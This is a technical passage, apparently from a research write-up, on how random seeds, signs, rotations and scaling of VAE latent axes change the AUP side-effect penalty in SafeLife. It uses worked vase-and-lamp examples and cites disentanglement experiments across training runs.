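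With a linear decoder and normal noise, the variance of the mean is $1-\sigma^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction that the axis follows and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A feature with 100 times the variance of the noise gives a reward with variance 0.99, and one with only twice the noise variance gives 0.5. A feature that shows up weakly on the screen therefore yields a smaller reward signal. Raising the weight on the KL term, usually called $\beta$ and equal to 1 in the standard VAE, has a similar effect. When Kalinin trained VAEs on handwritten zeros and ones and raised $\beta$ from 2 to 16, the average codes of the two digits moved closer until they nearly coincided. These differences in scale carry over to the penalty.

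### Why a diagonal posterior favours some orientations

Probabilistic PCA leaves the same rotation open as factor analysis. In the solution given in *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019), the best-fitting weights are the principal directions of the data, suitably scaled, multiplied by an arbitrary rotation. Rolínek and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for VAEs whose encoders can rotate freely. If we rotate the encoder's output and let the decoder rotate it back, the objective keeps its value. With a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and $d$ axes, the KL term is

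$$\tfrac12\big(\|m\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\ln\det\Sigma-d\big),$$

and a rotation changes neither the length of $m$ nor the trace or determinant of $\Sigma$.

The VAE objective equals the log-probability of the image minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior. Two models that differ only by a rotation of the latent axes give every image the same probability, but a diagonal encoder may be able to match the exact posterior in only one of them, which then has the higher objective.

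For example, suppose that, given an image, two latent coordinates are independent with variances 0.01 and 0.25. A diagonal encoder can represent this posterior perfectly. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The exact posterior has variance 0.13 on each new axis, with a correlation of 0.92 between them. The best diagonal approximation has no correlation and a variance of about 0.019 on both axes. The mismatch lowers the objective by about 0.96 for that image, so training can raise the objective by rotating the axes back. Both orientations fit the data equally well. The preference for one comes from the restricted encoder, so it is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

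Rolínek and colleagues explain the same preference through the noise that the encoder adds to the code. Noise does more damage on an axis to which the decoder responds strongly. The KL term makes low noise expensive, in effect fixing the product of the noise levels, and the encoder has to divide its precision between the axes. Their example is a decoder that turns the code $(x,y)$ into three numbers:

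$$(x,y)\mapsto(4x+y,\;-3x+y,\;5x-y).$$

Noise with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ causes an expected squared error of $50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2$. If the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ is fixed at 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{150}$, or about 24.5, reached by giving $x$ much less noise than $y$. After a 45-degree rotation the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5. They still add up to 53, but the smallest error rises to about 52.4 because noise on either axis now causes a large error. Rotating the original axes only slightly, so that the two columns of the decoder's matrix are orthogonal, lowers the error from 24.5 to about 23.2.

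For a nonlinear decoder, the corresponding matrix is the Jacobian, which gives how much each pixel changes when each latent coordinate moves slightly. Rolínek and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the training problem, every optimum has a Jacobian with orthogonal columns at every training image. The latent axes then point along the decoder's local principal directions. The first of these is the direction in which a small step changes the image most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the next largest effect, and so on. The simplification assumes squared reconstruction error, small noise on every axis in use and a decoder that is nearly linear over the width of that noise. Their title calls the result an "accident" because they assume that designers adopted diagonal covariances for computational convenience, without considering how the axes would be oriented.

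They tested the explanation by training VAEs with diagonal and with full covariance. Their measure of misalignment is 0 when every axis follows a local principal direction. On dSprites, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes, it averaged 1.08 for a standard VAE and 0.76 for one with $\beta=4$. The same model with a full covariance scored 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder, and a plain autoencoder scored 1.62. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the standard VAE scored 1.59 and a random decoder 2.11. The diagonal covariance reduces misalignment, but much of it remains on real images.

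### The linear case, and directions of equal strength

With a linear decoder the preference is exact. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) contains a proof that at the best solution the columns of the decoder are the scaled principal components of the data. It also shows that the VAE objective adds no local maxima to those of probabilistic PCA. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives a short derivation. For the best-fitting weights with an arbitrary rotation $Q$, the exact posterior covariance is

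$$\Sigma=\sigma^2\,Q^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}Q,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of variances along the principal directions. If these variances are all different, $\Sigma$ is diagonal only when $Q$ does no more than reorder the axes and flip their signs. Everything else that probabilistic PCA leaves free is gone. Allen also finds in simulations that the diagonal model takes notably longer to learn its parameters than the full one, because it has to find one of a few solutions instead of any of infinitely many. A short training run may therefore stop before the axes have finished turning.

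If two of the variances are equal, the argument fails for those two directions. If both coordinates in the earlier example have posterior variance 0.01, the uncertainty is the same in every direction. The covariance then stays diagonal after any rotation, so rotating the encoding does not increase the loss.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this with points spread evenly over a square and embedded in three dimensions. When the sides had equal length, four random restarts of a linear VAE gave four different orientations, with an average disentanglement score of 0.51 out of a maximum of 1. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. Linear ICA could have recovered the sides even at equal length because it relies on their independence, whereas the VAE responds only to differences in variance. In theory, any difference in variance settles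 the orientation, but the intermediate score at 1.2 suggests that nearly equal variances also cause problems in practice.

### Nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder can have different principal directions at different images, so alignment at each image doesn't by itself give one consistent set of axes. Relatedly, *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) reports that the linear VAE's code matches PCA closely and follows the overall variance of the data, while the nonlinear VAE is more sensitive to local variance.

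Allen proves that the distribution over images splits into independent factors, one per latent axis, exactly when the decoder meets two conditions. The latent axes must be the local principal directions at every point, and the strength of the decoder's response along one axis must not depend on the position along any other. Allen notes, citing Buchholz and colleagues, that the first condition alone is not enough to identify the factors.

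Diagonal posteriors push a VAE towards these conditions. Allen starts from an exact identity for the best normal posterior of an image $x$ in a VAE with normal noise,

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}J-(x-g(z))^{\top}H\big],$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $J$ its Jacobian and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, and the average runs over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. A diagonal encoder can satisfy the whole equation only if the off-diagonal entries on the right average to zero. Training therefore favours decoders for which they do. But an average of zero allows positive and negative entries to cancel, and the pressure acts only on codes that the encoder actually uses. Even where both terms are diagonal at each code, Allen's second condition follows only approximately. He suggests that these gaps may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is unreliable.

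Allen's identifiability theorem avoids the gaps by assuming that the process behind the data and the trained decoder both meet the two conditions and produce the same distribution. If certain curvatures of that distribution are also all different, the decoder recovers the independent factors up to order and sign. This narrows the freedom described by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, but nobody has shown that game screens come from such a process or that a trained VAE reaches the required decoder.

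Allen also uses "true factor" differently from its everyday sense. A linear VAE can mix brightness and walls in the same way as PCA, but Allen doesn't count this as a failure of identification, because the data determine only the principal components. This is a reasonable standard for an impact penalty, since AUP needs a definite coordinate more than it needs the original one.

### Alignment without meaning

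Kalinin studies the same preference for data that fall into separate classes, where the code has a region for each class and a boundary between them. How sharp the boundary is depends on how costly it is to confuse the classes, which he measures by

$$R=\frac{\|a_1-a_2\|^2}{8\beta\sigma_x^2}.$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the typical images of the two classes, and $\sigma_x^2$ is the decoder's noise variance. (This $R$ is unrelated to the reward function.) If the two classes are equally common, the best code separates them only if $R$ exceeds ½.

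With a diagonal posterior and two latent axes, the loss is higher for a boundary at 45 degrees to the axes than for one at right angles to an axis. The difference is 0.001 when the classes are barely separated and 0.281 at $R=10$, and it approaches $\tfrac12\ln2$, about 0.347, as $R$ grows. With $d$ axes, the limit for a boundary tilted equally towards all of them is $\tfrac12\ln d$. The difference stays finite because the encoder can partly adapt to a tilted boundary. In the example with variances 0.01 and 0.25, by contrast, the penalty would grow without limit as the variances moved further apart.

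Kalinin warns that such alignment "does not identify an axis with a named physical factor". In one of his calculations, three classes of data all vary along the same continuous factor, and the layout with the lowest loss puts class on the same axis as the factor rather than on a separate one. The axes are then aligned in the technical sense, but one of them mixes two things that a person would want to keep apart.

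Trained networks can also mix factors. Kalinin trained a VAE with two latent axes on randomly rotated images of the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8. The codes formed nested rings, with average radii ranging from 0.40 for zeros to 2.24 for ones. Distance from the centre indicated the digit, and position around the ring indicated its orientation. A reward equal to either coordinate would therefore depend on both the digit and its orientation.

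Even where the axes are unique, they depend on how the designers measure the data. In the earlier PCA example with two sensors, the first component was $0.85\,s_1+1.38\,s_2$. If we record the second sensor, which measures $s_2$ alone, in units ten times smaller, its readings become ten times larger and the component becomes about $0.10\,s_1+10.05\,s_2$, which is almost entirely $s_2$. The axis changes with the units, even though every random seed would give the same axis for any one choice of units.

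### A single latent axis

With one latent axis, full and diagonal covariances are the same thing, a single variance. The remaining freedom in the latent coordinate is easy to determine. Suppose $z$ is standard normal and $T$ is a continuous one-to-one map from the real line to itself such that $T(z)$ is standard normal too. A map of this kind must either increase everywhere or decrease everywhere. Let $\Phi$ again be the standard normal's cumulative distribution function. If $T$ increases, then $T(z)\le T(a)$ exactly when $z\le a$, so

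$$\Phi\big(T(a)\big)=\Phi(a)\quad\text{and hence}\quad T(a)=a.$$

If $T$ decreases, then $T(z)\le T(a)$ exactly when $z\ge a$, so

$$\Phi\big(T(a)\big)=1-\Phi(a)=\Phi(-a)\quad\text{and hence}\quad T(a)=-a.$$

The only possible latent coordinates are $z$ and $-z$, so SafeLife's default encoder has no rotation problem. The prior also rules out stretching one part of the axis and squeezing another.

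The training objective does not determine the sign of a latent axis. Flipping the sign of the encoder's mean and of the decoder's first-layer weights for that axis leaves the reconstructions and the KL term unchanged. If the initial weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero, each set of weights is as likely as its sign-flipped counterpart, and training the two produces sign-flipped results. Over many random seeds, each sign should come up half the time.

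The map that reverses the stretch between $-1$ and $1$ and leaves the rest of the line alone also preserves the normal distribution, but it jumps at both ends of the stretch. A continuous decoder can't reproduce these jumps exactly, though it can approximate them by changing very steeply. Clustered data allow many such rearrangements. Kalinin placed the average images of six handwritten digits on a single axis and computed the loss for all 720 possible orders. Reversing an order changes only the sign of the axis, so there are at most 360 different losses. The loss tends to be lower when similar digits are next to each other. The data and the loss therefore determine the best order, but if a network starts with a worse one, small training steps may not easily rearrange whole clusters.

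The feature that the axis follows is a separate matter from the choice of latent coordinate. With a linear decoder, the axis follows the direction of greatest variance in the screens and leaves out the rest. If two features tie for the greatest variance, the axis can follow either of them or any mixture, with equally good results. Each of these solutions falls short of the real distribution of screens by the same amount, but they are not formally equivalent models because each predicts a different distribution. If one feature has variance 1.01 and the other 1.00, following the second raises the squared reconstruction error by only 0.01, and a slightly different sample of random play could reverse their order.

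A nonlinear encoder can also fold two features into one coordinate. As the code increases, it sweeps through the whole range of one feature at a low level of the other, then sweeps back at a somewhat higher level, like a person mowing a lawn in strips. In Kalinin's idealized model, the best number of strips grows roughly as the square root of the second feature's strength, with 3, 4 and 6 strips at strengths 4, 8 and 16. His trained networks rarely folded features this way. Given three features and two axes, they usually dropped the third feature or mixed it with the others.

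Shrinking and greying the SafeLife screens before training may also influence what the axis records. Kalinin found a similar effect from blurring when calculating where a rare shape, a square with rounded corners, would go in a latent space dominated by circles and squares. At several frequencies, the rare shape had its own region when the loss compared raw pixels, but it became part of the boundary between circles and squares when the images were blurred first.

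It is not known what the axis encodes in SafeLife. If the screens from the eight training levels form separate clusters, the coordinate might mostly indicate which level the agent is in and change only a little with events inside a level. Turner and colleagues found that agents with one latent axis earned less reward as the number of training levels grew. They suspect that one dimension is too few to encode many levels properly, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn. They leave open why a one-dimensional code gives a learnable reward at all.

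## Which changes of latent coordinates change the penalty

Training may not determine a latent axis's sign, its orientation among directions of similar strength or, for some models, its scale. This ambiguity matters to AUP only if it changes the penalty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which they developed for programs that infer a reward function from human behaviour. Several reward functions can fit the data equally well, and an application tolerates this ambiguity if it gives the same result for all of them. Computing an optimal policy tolerates a lot of ambiguity because it only requires knowing which actions are best in each state. AUP tolerates less because its penalty depends on the size of the differences between action values.

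### A vase and a lamp

An invented toy example shows the sizes involved. A room contains a vase and a lamp. The variable $v$ is $+1$ while the vase is intact and $-1$ once it is broken, and nobody can mend a broken vase. The variable $l$ is $+1$ when the lamp is on and $-1$ when it is off. At every step, the agent can smash the vase or do nothing (the no-op), and in either case it can also set the lamp on or off.

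Let $\gamma=0.9$, so that a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and let each action earn the reward of the state it leads to. (The SafeLife reward instead uses the state in which the action starts, which would multiply every penalty below by 0.9.) The vase starts intact. The table compares smashing it with the no-op, with the lamp in its best position in both cases.

| Auxiliary reward | Value of the no-op | Value of smashing | Penalty |
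|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| $v+1$ | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| $3v$ | 30 | −30 | 60 |
| Discounted change in $v$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| $-v$ | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| $l$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $(v+l)/\sqrt2$ | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

### Adding a constant

Adding a constant $b$ to an auxiliary reward raises the reward by $b$ at every future step, whatever the agent does. The best plan therefore stays the same, and the value of every action rises by $b/(1-\gamma)$. Turner and colleagues prove that this increase cancels when the penalty subtracts one action value from another. In the example, replacing $v$ with $v+1$ raises both values by 10 and leaves the penalty at 20.

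This argument assumes that rewards go on forever. If the agent can end the episode, the constant counts only for the remaining steps, and their number may depend on the action. For example, an auxiliary reward could be the same number $c$ in every state, with an exit that ends the episode and gives no further reward. If $c=0.5$, the no-op has value 5 and leaving has value 0, so the penalty for leaving is 5. If $c=-0.5$, the best plan after a no-op is to leave one step later, so the no-op has value $-0.5$ and the penalty is 0.5. Lowering the reward by 1 in every state therefore reduces the penalty by a factor of ten.

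*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a similar problem in learning from human preferences, where an arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. The problem disappears if every episode has the same length, and the paper suggests that this may partly explain why researchers often fix the length.

SafeLife episodes vary in length. On one task, Turner and colleagues report that agents trained with AUP ended up with episodes averaging about 780 steps, against 472 for agents trained without a penalty. The encoder's zero point therefore matters if the auxiliary value network treats the end of an episode as the end of all reward. An ideally trained VAE puts zero at the average of its training codes, so leaving a level would forfeit positive auxiliary reward where the attainable codes are above average and avoid negative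 reward where they are below it.

### Multiplying by a positive factor

Multiplying an auxiliary reward by a positive number $k$ multiplies every action value, and therefore the penalty $P$, by $k$. Since the AUP reward contains the product $\lambda P$, this has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by $k$. The agent's behaviour may therefore change even though the auxiliary goal does not. Turner and colleagues varied the final value of $\lambda$ in SafeLife and found that the agent became more conservative at 0.5 than at the default of 0.1, and that it stopped moving altogether at still higher values.

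The latent axes of a VAE normally differ in scale by less than a factor of five. In the earlier linear example, the encoder means for a strong and a weak feature had variances of 0.99 and 0.5, so their rewards differ in scale by a factor of about 1.4. For a fivefold difference, the encoder mean on one axis would need a variance of about 0.04 or less, and that axis would carry very little information.

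The random weights may matter more. If the SafeLife code multiplies a single latent coordinate by a random number between 0 and 1, as the appendix describes, the effective final $\lambda$ can be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. It would be below 0.01 in one run out of ten.

The same reasoning applies to the experiments with several auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight, all with a one-axis encoder. Every auxiliary reward in a run was therefore the encoder's output or a positive multiple of it, so they all set the same goal. With exact action values, adding more could change only the size of the penalty. Turner and colleagues write that the results for four and eight surprised them, because more auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds, where each reward was drawn independently and set a different goal.

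If an encoder has several axes, rescaling all of them by the same factor is again equivalent to changing $\lambda$. Rescaling only one axis changes that feature's weight relative to the others in a weighted sum, and so changes the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. It starts from any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds its discounted change at each step:

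$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole sequence of states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ nearly all of the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the agent's starting state, so every action value in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the AUP penalty does not change.

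An auxiliary reward for the discounted change in a latent coordinate, $\gamma E(s')-E(s)$, instead of its level therefore consists only of shaping. Every action in $s$ has the value $-E(s)$, so the penalty is zero for every action. In the vase example, the no-op earns $0.9-1=-0.1$ at every step, for a discounted total of $-1$. Smashing the vase earns $-1.9$ at once and $+0.1$ at every later step, which also gives a discounted total of $-1$.

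Rewarding the plain change $E(s')-E(s)$ produces a small penalty. The plain change equals the discounted change plus $(1-\gamma)E(s')$, so its penalty is $1-\gamma$ times the penalty for rewarding the level. The penalty for smashing the vase would be 2 instead of 20.

Shaping can also change which policy is best when episodes have an end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that when an episode stops after $N$ steps, the shaping terms add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000 and a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The second goal is better without shaping, but shaping makes the first better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$. The paper's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever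 an episode stops. If the auxiliary reward is the discounted change in a latent, omitting this step leaves a penalty that depends on the encoder's output for the last screen. If the vase episode lasted five steps, smashing the vase at the start would leave a penalty of $2\times0.9^5$, or about 1.2.

These results concern exact action values, whereas SafeLife uses learned ones. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial action values. Two auxiliary rewards that differ only by shaping may therefore give different penalties if learning stops early, though the difference would vanish with enough training.

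### What else leaves the penalty unchanged

The penalty for one auxiliary reward depends only on the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')$, which is how far an action falls short of the best one:

$$\big|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)\big| = \big|A^*(s,a)-A^*(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal advantage exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping and by redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. If there are no terminal states, adding a constant to the reward is shaping with a constant potential.

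If a reward depends only on the current state, as the SafeLife reward does, redistribution is not possible and shaping is more restricted. Shaping must not make the reward depend on the next state, so all the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, those two states must have equal potentials. If this holds throughout a connected environment, shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

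However, two rewards can give the same penalty even when their advantages differ, because the penalty takes an absolute value. Suppose an agent earns 20 for smashing the vase, $-18$ for every step at which it leaves the intact vase alone, and nothing once the vase is broken. The no-op is then worth $-18+0.9\times20=0$ and smashing is worth 20. The penalty is 20, just as under $v$, although this reward favours breaking the vase. Equal penalties therefore don't prove equal goals, although an encoder could not supply such a reward, because the reward depends on actions as well as states.

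### Reversing the sign

Under $-v$, the goal is a broken vase. If the agent does nothing for one step, it gets $-1$, then smashes the vase at the next step and collects $+1$ from then on, for a total of $-1+0.9\times10=8$. Smashing the vase immediately gives 10. The penalty is 2, compared with 20 under $v$.

The two penalties differ because an agent that maximizes $-R$ minimizes $R$, so its optimal value is minus the lowest total of $R$ it can reach. The penalty under $R$ measures how an action changes the highest attainable total of $R$, and the penalty under $-R$ measures how it changes the lowest. Smashing the vase reduces the highest attainable total of $v$ from 10 to $-10$, because the agent can never again have an intact vase. It reduces the lowest only from $-8$ to $-10$, because the agent could have broken the vase one step later.

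The gap between the penalties under $v$ and $-v$ depends on how soon the agent gets another chance to smash the vase. If an agent that doesn't smash it must wait $m$ steps for the next chance, the penalty under $-v$ is $20(1-\gamma^m)$, which is 2 for $m=1$ and about 13 for $m=10$. If the vase is about to go behind glass forever, the penalty is 20 under both $v$ and $-v$, because either choice is then permanent.

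With $m=1$, the ratio between the two penalties is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it grows as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. The ratio is 10 in this example, about 33 at SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, and 250 at 0.996, the default in the 2019 gridworlds. Which sign gives the larger penalty depends on the action. The negative sign does so for an action that permanently raises the latent coordinate, such as building something that nobody can remove.

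For a single-axis VAE, sign reversal is the most important transformation considered here. The sign depends on chance during training, and no adjustment of $\lambda$ can compensate for a reversal. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold would restore the penalty for smashing the vase, but would also multiply the penalty for every other action by ten.

### Stretching an axis unevenly

A nonlinear warp replaces the latent coordinate $z$ with $h(z)$, where $h$ is an increasing function. The order of the states stays the same, but the distances between them change. These distances matter because rewards are summed over time and averaged over random outcomes.

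The vase coordinate has only two values, so applying any increasing function to it amounts to multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant. With a third value, such a function can also change the relative sizes of the penalties. Suppose the vase can also be chipped, again beyond repair, and let the coordinate be $+1$ for an intact vase, $-1$ for a broken one and $h$ for a chipped one. The penalty for chipping the vase is $10(1-h)$, which is 10 when $h=0$, 2 when $h=0.8$ and 18 when $h=-0.8$. In all three cases, the penalty for breaking it is 20 and the best plan is to leave the vase alone. An encoder that puts chipped vases close to intact ones therefore makes the penalty for chipping small.

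When outcomes depend on chance, even the best plan can change. Suppose the agent must choose between chipping the vase for certain and tossing a coin that leaves it either intact or broken. The coin toss is worth 0 on average and chipping is worth $10h$, so the agent should chip the vase when $h=0.8$ and toss the coin when $h=-0.8$. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that increasing transformations of the reward do not always preserve optimal policies, even if they keep zero fixed. Optimal policies are also a poor guide to the penalty, as the different penalties for chipping show.

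The fixed prior of a single-axis VAE rules out smooth warps of this kind. A plain autoencoder still allows them, and the codes of a VAE that has not finished training may also be spaced differently.

### Turning the axes

When the axes rotate, a coordinate that followed one feature comes to follow a mixture. Let the auxiliary reward be $v\cos\theta+l\sin\theta$. The agent can always put the lamp in the position that the reward favours, so the lamp adds $10|\sin\theta|$ to the value of both actions and cancels. Only the vase part is left:

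$$P(\text{smash})=\begin{cases}20\cos\theta & \text{if }\cos\theta\ge 0,\\ 2\,|\cos\theta| & \text{if }\cos\theta<0.\end{cases}$$

At $\theta=0$ the penalty is 20. It falls to 14.1 at 45 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees, where the reward depends only on the lamp. It then rises again, but only to 2. From 90 degrees onward, the agent could smash the vase with little or no penalty, although the encoder still records the vase's state on its other axis.

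Rotating the latent code preserves all its information and, if the model's posterior can rotate with it, the whole training objective. But the rotation can still remove the penalty for a particular kind of damage. The choice of which feature to encode can do the same. If an encoder had only one axis and used it for the lamp, there would be no penalty for smashing the vase, whatever the sign and scale of that axis.

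### How the weights are drawn

When the encoder has several axes, SafeLife's random weights between 0 and 1 make even the average penalty depend on the signs and orientation of those axes. Suppose the encoder outputs exactly $v$ and $l$. The penalty for smashing the vase is then 20 times the weight on $v$, and averages 10. If training reverses the vase axis, so that the encoder outputs $-v$ and $l$, the weight on $v$ is always negative. The penalty is then twice the absolute value of that weight, and averages 1. The first encoder gives ten times the average penalty of the second, although both carry the same information.

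Rotations have effects of similar size. Turning the axes 45 degrees one way makes the weight on $v$ the sum of the two random weights divided by $\sqrt2$, and the average penalty is 14.1. Turning them 45 degrees the other way makes that weight the difference divided by $\sqrt2$, and the average is about 2.6. Over all orientations, the average ranges from about 0.9 to 14.1.

Now draw each weight from a standard normal distribution instead. If an orthogonal matrix $M$ rotates or reflects the code, then

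$$\phi\cdot(Mz)=(M^{\top}\phi)\cdot z,$$

so changing the code by $M$ is equivalent to changing the weights by $M^\top$. Independent standard normal weights have the same distribution after any rotation or reflection. The distribution of auxiliary goals is therefore the same for every orientation of the encoder. In the example, the weight on $v$ is always standard normal, and the average penalty is

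$$\frac{20+2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 8.8.$$

Any distribution of weights that favours no direction would also work. Unit-length weights at a uniformly random angle give an average of $22/\pi$, or about 7.0.

The result concerns the average over draws. In a single draw, the weight on $v$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the penalty averages about 16 when it is positive and about 1.6 when it is negative. The average over 30 independent draws, the default in the gridworlds, has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of about 2.0. Other changes to the encoder still alter the average penalty, even with normal weights. If the encoder records $v$ at half its usual scale, the average penalty halves. If the encoder drops the vase altogether, the penalty for smashing it is zero.

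Weights between 0 and 1 also produce auxiliary rewards that resemble one another. For a large number of axes $Z$, the product $\phi\cdot\phi'$ of two independent weight vectors is close to $Z/4$, and the squared length of each is close to $Z/3$. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about $\tfrac34$ (an angle of about 41 degrees), whereas independent normal weight vectors are nearly at right angles. If the latent coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, two SafeLife rewards from the same encoder then have a correlation of about 0.75 across screens. Because the weights are positive, all the weight vectors lie on one side of the latent space, and the signs that the axes receive in training determine which side.

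The gridworld rewards of 2019 did not have this problem, because they were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One minus such a number has the same distribution as the number itself, so every goal was as likely as its reverse. The SafeLife variant without an autoencoder gives each pixel a random positive weight, so the sign of its reward doesn't depend on training either. But that reward is always higher for brighter pixels, and different draws tend to give similar goals.

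### Dividing by the value of doing nothing

Turner and colleagues included the normalizing term in the 2019 version of AUP because the overall size of the auxiliary action values is arbitrary. In their experiments they divided by the summed values of the no-op, so that the AUP reward was

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

A positive factor common to all the auxiliary rewards now cancels. Under $v$, the ratio for smashing the vase is $20/10=2$, and under $3v$ it is $60/30=2$. A factor applied to only one of several auxiliary rewards does not cancel. With $v$ and $l$ as the auxiliary rewards, the ratio is $20/20=1$, but with $3v$ and $l$ it is $60/40=1.5$.

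However, this division makes the normalized penalty depend on constants added to $v$. Adding 1 to $v$ leaves the unnormalized penalty at 20 but raises the value of the no-op from 10 to 20, so the normalized penalty falls from 2 to 1, even though the agent's attainable outcomes and their order are the same.

The formula can fail when rewards are negative. Under $v-1$ the no-op has value 0, so the ratio is undefined. Under $v-1.5$ the no-op has value $-5$ and the ratio is $20/(-5)=-4$, so the agent would receive a bonus for smashing the vase. Turner and colleagues avoided this by requiring positive auxiliary rewards, which was easy to satisfy with numbers drawn between 0 and 1. VAE latents average zero over the training data, so they also take negative values. If an axis mainly distinguishes between levels, the codes for an entire level may be negative, which would make the no-op's value negative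 everywhere in that level.

Positive auxiliary rewards also made $\lambda$ easy to interpret in the gridworlds. Reaching the goal earned a task reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which every auxiliary value was zero. The penalty for reaching the goal therefore equalled the normalizing term, and the AUP reward was $1-\lambda$. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. This threshold no longer holds when the auxiliary rewards have both signs. For example, if two auxiliary rewards give the no-op values of 10 and $-8$, the ratio of the penalty for ending the episode to the normalizing term is $18/2=9$.

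Turner and colleagues also allow normalizing by the penalty of some mild action. They prove that the AUP reward then stays the same if all the auxiliary rewards get the same positive rescaling and shift. This version needs a mild action whose penalty is not zero, and it doesn't solve the sign problem. Suppose the agent can throw a cloth over the vase, which sets $v$ to $-1$ for a single step. The penalty for this is 2 under both $v$ and $-v$. If this is the mild action, the normalized penalty for smashing the vase is 10 under $v$ but only 1 under $-v$.

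## How much learned axes differ from one training run to the next

Reversing or rotating an encoder's axes can change an AUP penalty by a factor of ten or more. How often training runs differ in these ways has to be measured. Most measurements compare runs either with known factors of variation or with each other, and the two comparisons can give different results.

### Disentanglement scores across 50 seeds

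Locatello and colleagues ran the largest experiment, training over 14,000 VAEs with ten latent axes each. They trained one VAE for each combination of six training objectives, six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and eight image data sets, all with the same network architecture. The objectives modify the standard VAE to encourage disentanglement, and the regularization strength ($\beta$ in the simplest case) sets how strongly they do so. Each image is labelled with the factors that produced it, such as an object's shape, size and position.

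Every trained model then received several disentanglement scores. One of them, the mutual information gap, is based on the two axes that carry the most information about a known factor. The difference between how much information each carries is divided by the information needed to specify the factor, then averaged over all factors. The score is 1 if a single axis determines each factor and no other axis reveals anything about it, and 0 if the top two axes carry equal information about every factor.

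On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. Often a run with a poor setting and a good seed beat a run with a good setting and a poor seed. The percentages depend on the settings they tried, since a narrower range of strengths would have left a larger share to the seed. The scores are also imperfect. Two models that looked about equally disentangled had mutual information gaps of 0.66 and 0.33, while another score reversed their order, at 0.77 and 0.94.

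Locatello and colleagues found no measure that reliably identified the good runs without labels. They tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and a measure of dependence between the axes. They also chose settings by their score on one seed and compared them with randomly chosen settings on another. The chosen settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when the score and data set stayed the same. This fell to 59.6% on a different data set and to 52.7% when the score changed too. A designer who trains several encoders for AUP therefore can't expect to identify the one with the most sensible axes from the training loss.

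These scores compare each run's axes with known factors, so two runs can get the same score even if their axes differ. For example, if the true factors are brightness and walls, and one run rotates them by 30 degrees while another rotates them by 30 degrees the opposite way, both runs get the same score, but their first axes have a correlation of only 0.5. Two runs also score the same if both follow the factors perfectly but one reverses the signs. However, if two runs with the same settings get clearly different scores, their axes must differ by more than order and sign. The experiment therefore establishes that seeds change the axes, but not how far apart two typical runs are.

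Codes sampled from the encoder's distribution were largely uncorrelated across axes, as the objectives were designed to make them. The encoder's means, however, were often correlated, and for $\beta$-VAEs the dependence grew with $\beta$. The SafeLife reward probably uses these means, so two correlated axes could reinforce or cancel each other in its weighted sums, depending on their signs.

### Comparing runs with each other

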